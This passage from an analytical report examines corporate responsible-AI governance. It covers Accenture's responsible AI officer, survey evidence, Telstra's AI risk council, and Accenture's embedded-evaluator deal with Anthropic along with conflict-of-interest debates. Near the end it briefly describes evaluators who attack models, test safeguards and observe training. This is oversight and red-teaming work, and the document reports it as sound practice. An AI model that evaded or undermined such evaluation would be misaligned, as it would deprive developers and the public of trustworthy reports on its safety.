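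Other surveys show how much the results depend on wording. In an earlier one by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, a little under a quarter of organizations had a "fully implemented" responsible AI programme. For each measure EY asked about, fewer than 2% of organizations had no plans to introduce it. *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, by the IT services company Infosys, gives the same 2% figure as Accenture, but the two are not directly comparable. According to Digitalisation World's *Insights from Infosys*, Infosys surveyed more than 1,500 executives in six countries and counted the companies that met the standard of its own index.

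These firms all sell advice or technology in this market, so their agreement that clients are unprepared isn't independent confirmation. PwC (2025) also claims "measurable returns" from responsible AI, but the results it gives are leaders' opinions. For example, 55% say responsible AI improves customer experience and innovation.

Neither Accenture nor Stanford appears to have published a repeat survey in 2025 or 2026 that includes its questions and scoring. The 2024 follow-up again found no company at the top stage overall, but it came only about half a year later and used a higher minimum revenue. It also found that less than 1% of organizations feel fully prepared for new AI laws, which readers could easily confuse with the first "less than 1%" figure.

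The most useful evidence from a competitor is EY's (2025) test of what executives know about AI controls. In August and September 2025, EY asked 975 top executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. EY sells help with this too, but wrong answers are harder to dismiss than executives' negative opinions of their own companies. The result also casts doubt on the Stanford survey, which relied on similar executives to report which controls their companies had in place.

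## Has the post made responsible AI a lasting corporate function?

If most top executives can't match AI risks to the right controls, a company has good reason to employ someone who can. Chakraborty told HFS Research in the July 2024 interview that boards were asking chief executives what they were doing about AI risk, and that he expected the leading companies in each industry to respond by appointing someone. "It's not a plus-one. It is the job," he said, using "plus-one" to mean a duty added to an existing post. He thought the new posts would start to appear within 12 to 18 months, depending on how mature a company was in its use of data and AI.

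David Cushman, the interviewer, doubted that the titles would last. He compared them to "chief digital officer", a title he thought had become less common after companies had used it for a while to signal that digital business mattered. He suspected that some companies would appoint responsible AI officers mainly to show the market that they took the subject seriously.

Both men could be right, because a title can disappear when a company loses interest or when the work becomes a normal part of other people's jobs. A retailer without a chief digital officer may still do most of its business online. Counting officers is therefore only a rough measure of whether responsible AI has lasted as a function. Better signs are whether somebody still has the time and authority to review AI systems, and whether a company looks for a successor when its first officer leaves. Accenture has not faced that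 decision yet, because Chakraborty is the only person to have held the post.

### Testing the forecast

Chakraborty's timeframe of 12 to 18 months fell between July 2025 and January 2026. The best baseline for a test is the Stanford and Accenture survey of early 2024, in which 25.2% of companies, or about 250, reported a dedicated C-level (top-executive) role for responsible AI.

If a quarter of large companies already had such an executive, Chakraborty was predicting something that had largely happened. It seems more likely that respondents counted generously, for example by including a chief data officer who also handled AI risk. They were describing their own companies, few of which had many controls fully in place.

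Nobody appears to have asked similar companies the same question since January 2026, so there is no good way to measure a rise. Chakraborty also worded the forecast loosely, saying only that people would "start seeing" the new roles, so a handful of appointments would make it true.

Appointing an officer also doesn't guarantee working controls. Even if all eight companies at the survey's top operational level had a dedicated executive, about 97% of the companies with one fell short of that level. Strict scoring explains some of this, but many companies had evidently filled the post, or said they had, well before they finished putting controls in place.

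Chakraborty also told HFS Research that Accenture was "probably the first of our kind in our industry". Microsoft had a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, by 2022, and Salesforce had appointed a chief ethical and humane use officer before that, though he could fairly say that technology companies belong to another industry. But BCG, which competes with Accenture for consulting work, also had a chief AI ethics officer by 2022. Accenture may have been the first large consulting company to use its exact title, but it wasn't the first to put a senior person in charge of responsible AI.

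### One officer with two jobs

Chakraborty soon took on a second role. In late 2024, he moved to Melbourne to help lead Accenture's joint venture with Telstra, while keeping his responsible AI title. Within the previous six months or so, he had told HFS Research that responsible AI work was not an add-on to another job.

Accenture and Telstra announced their proposed joint venture on 15 January 2025 (Accenture, 2025). It would run for seven years, with Accenture owning 60% and Telstra 40%. It was meant to speed up Telstra's data and AI plans, which included modernising its data platforms, improving its network and customer service, and redesigning business processes around AI agents that carry out tasks from start to finish. Telstra would keep control of the strategy, and the venture would help deliver it. Telstra also planned to cut its data and AI suppliers from 18 to two: this venture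 and an older one with the data company Quantium.

Chakraborty's attention looks divided between two demanding jobs, running a venture that has to modernise a national telecommunications company's data systems and overseeing AI rules for more than 700,000 people. Accenture could have appointed another executive if it believed the second job needed one full time. It may have given more of the daily work to Chakraborty's deputies, but it has not published how the duties are divided.

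A more favourable reading is that Accenture moved its responsible AI chief to a role where he could apply his own advice. The companies promised to embed "responsible AI by design" in the venture. An executive who has to deliver working systems on a deadline will quickly learn which controls slow people down for no good reason. Chakraborty has argued all along that governance should be part of how companies build AI, and a co-chief executive has far more power over that than an adviser.

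But the same executive is then responsible for both speed and restraint. When a project is late and a test result is unclear, a co-chief executive has a commercial reason to go ahead, so it would help if someone outside the venture could object. The World Economic Forum playbook that Chakraborty introduced recommends separating the people who deliver AI from those who check it. Telstra's control over strategy and its own review process may provide that separation, but Accenture's announcement does not cover who approves the venture's systems.

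The effect on jobs is another test, since the last of Chakraborty's five steps includes workforce impact. The companies made the proposal subject to consultation with Telstra's employees and unions. Telstra's core data and AI staff in Australia and India would receive offers to join the venture, and those working there at the end of the seven years would be offered a role at Telstra. The companies also expected the venture to become "more efficient and streamlined" over time. That usually means fewer staff, and the offer of a role at the end of the term would not help anyone who left earlier. The announcement included no estimate of job losses and no assessment of the effects on staff. Given Chakraborty's own advice, it would have been natural for the venture to publish such an assessment.

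His public work since then has covered both jobs. He spoke to Fortune in December 2025 about trust and the returns from AI. In 2026 he joined the board of TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, which fits his Telstra work at least as well as his responsible AI role.

### How Telstra governs AI

The Human Technology Institute, part of the University of Technology Sydney, published the fullest recent account of AI governance at Telstra, *Lighthouse Case Study*, in May 2026. It covers how Telstra redesigned the council that approves its riskier uses of AI.

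Telstra's old council included staff from legal, data, cyber security, privacy and other teams. It sometimes repeated checks other departments had already made, and it discussed early ideas in the same meetings as projects that were almost ready, so some discussions ended without a decision. Telstra replaced it with an AI Risk Oversight Council, which holds informal discussions about early ideas and separate formal meetings for approval. The new council meets weekly instead of every two weeks. It confirms that the privacy and security teams have completed their reviews but doesn't repeat them. Telstra also added members from human resources and customer design, because AI affects staff and customers.

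A Telstra employee who wants to introduce an AI system now goes through one online process:

1. The employee answers yes-or-no questions in plain English and enters the system in a register that all staff can see.
2. The answers help to classify the system as high or low impact. Telstra dropped the "medium" category because people found it ambiguous.
3. The council reviews every high-impact system. The AI risk team checks the low-impact entries once a month.

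If an employee wrongly rates a system as low impact under the simpler process, the system could presumably run for several weeks before the risk team notices. The monthly check limits the damage, and a form that non-technical staff can understand should produce fewer errors.

Telstra got more than 18,000 staff to complete a course on responsible AI by making it a condition of getting a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Staff also had to complete a course on the tool itself. Accenture required ethics and compliance training for the people who work most directly with AI, whereas Telstra tied its training to a tool that ordinary office staff wanted to use.

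These arrangements fit much of Chakraborty's advice, especially on keeping an inventory and rating risks. But the Human Technology Institute's study does not mention him, Accenture or the joint venture, so it is not evidence that the venture improved anything. Telstra already had a council and a review process in 2024, when the institute published an earlier case study. The venture may have influenced the redesign, but Telstra could equally have done it alone.

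The study does support the idea that governance can last without a famous title. The only Telstra employee it quotes is Chris Dolman, whose title is Data and AI Risk and Ethics Principal, and a council and a risk team are responsible for most of the work it describes. Telstra's senior executives back them, and scorecard measures turn that support into specific tasks. But the study does not report how many proposals the council has rejected or whether the faster process has let more faults through.

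### Accenture as an outside evaluator

Accenture gave responsible AI more weight in 2026, in ways that did not depend on Chakraborty's post. In August, one of its executives called on every company to name someone responsible for AI risk. This is a smaller demand than Chakraborty's, because a company could meet it by adding the duty to its general counsel's job. That is realistic for the many companies that will never pay for a separate officer.

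The agreement with Anthropic followed on 18 September. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, so Accenture staff will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow release decisions, question employees and report incidents. It gave Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as one reason for the choice.

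The evaluation work differs from Chakraborty's programme, which checks how Accenture uses AI and helps clients check their own use. The evaluators will examine the company that makes the model. Accenture's Faculty business leads the work, and no public account of the agreement appears to connect Chakraborty with it. The agreement shows that Accenture sees a large market in AI risk. Investors seem to have agreed, since Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

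The obvious objection is that Accenture already does a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that by September 2026, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture sells to its clients.

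On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies they examine. It does not name Accenture, but Accenture fails this condition. The signatories also asked for control over what evaluators publish, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

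Anthropic concedes that funding is a weak point. It will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic defends this by saying neither source exists yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and said it remained responsible for the safety of its models.

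A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) returned to the question of independence, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a better case under this test because it has thousands of other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, while a small evaluator with one big customer might not. But a financially secure company can still want to protect a profitable partnership, which is the problem the open letter addresses.

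Anthropic's stronger answer is that Accenture will not be the only evaluator. By October, Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. If Accenture also published enough detail, readers could compare the two sets of findings and see whether Accenture had missed or played down a serious fault that METR found. Outsiders need such comparisons because Anthropic keeps some of the evidence confidential for security and commercial reasons.

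Nonprofits also have conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between the open letter's organisers and the AI industry. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, one of the signatories, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before co-founding a member organisation of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that donors have given their stakes to charity and former employees have sold their shares, but thinks the real issue is whether the public can trust the arrangement as a whole.

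Bak-Coleman's essay does not discuss Accenture, but it quotes a useful test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many people would probably have less trust in Accenture's, because its ties are direct and current and involve selling the product under examination. The ties the essay describes are mostly through a charity or a former job, so they are weaker but also harder for outsiders to see.

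Other AI developers have not followed Anthropic in hiring a consulting company. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which specialise in testing or analysing AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four choices but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo's terms are unusually clear about publication. Its team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.
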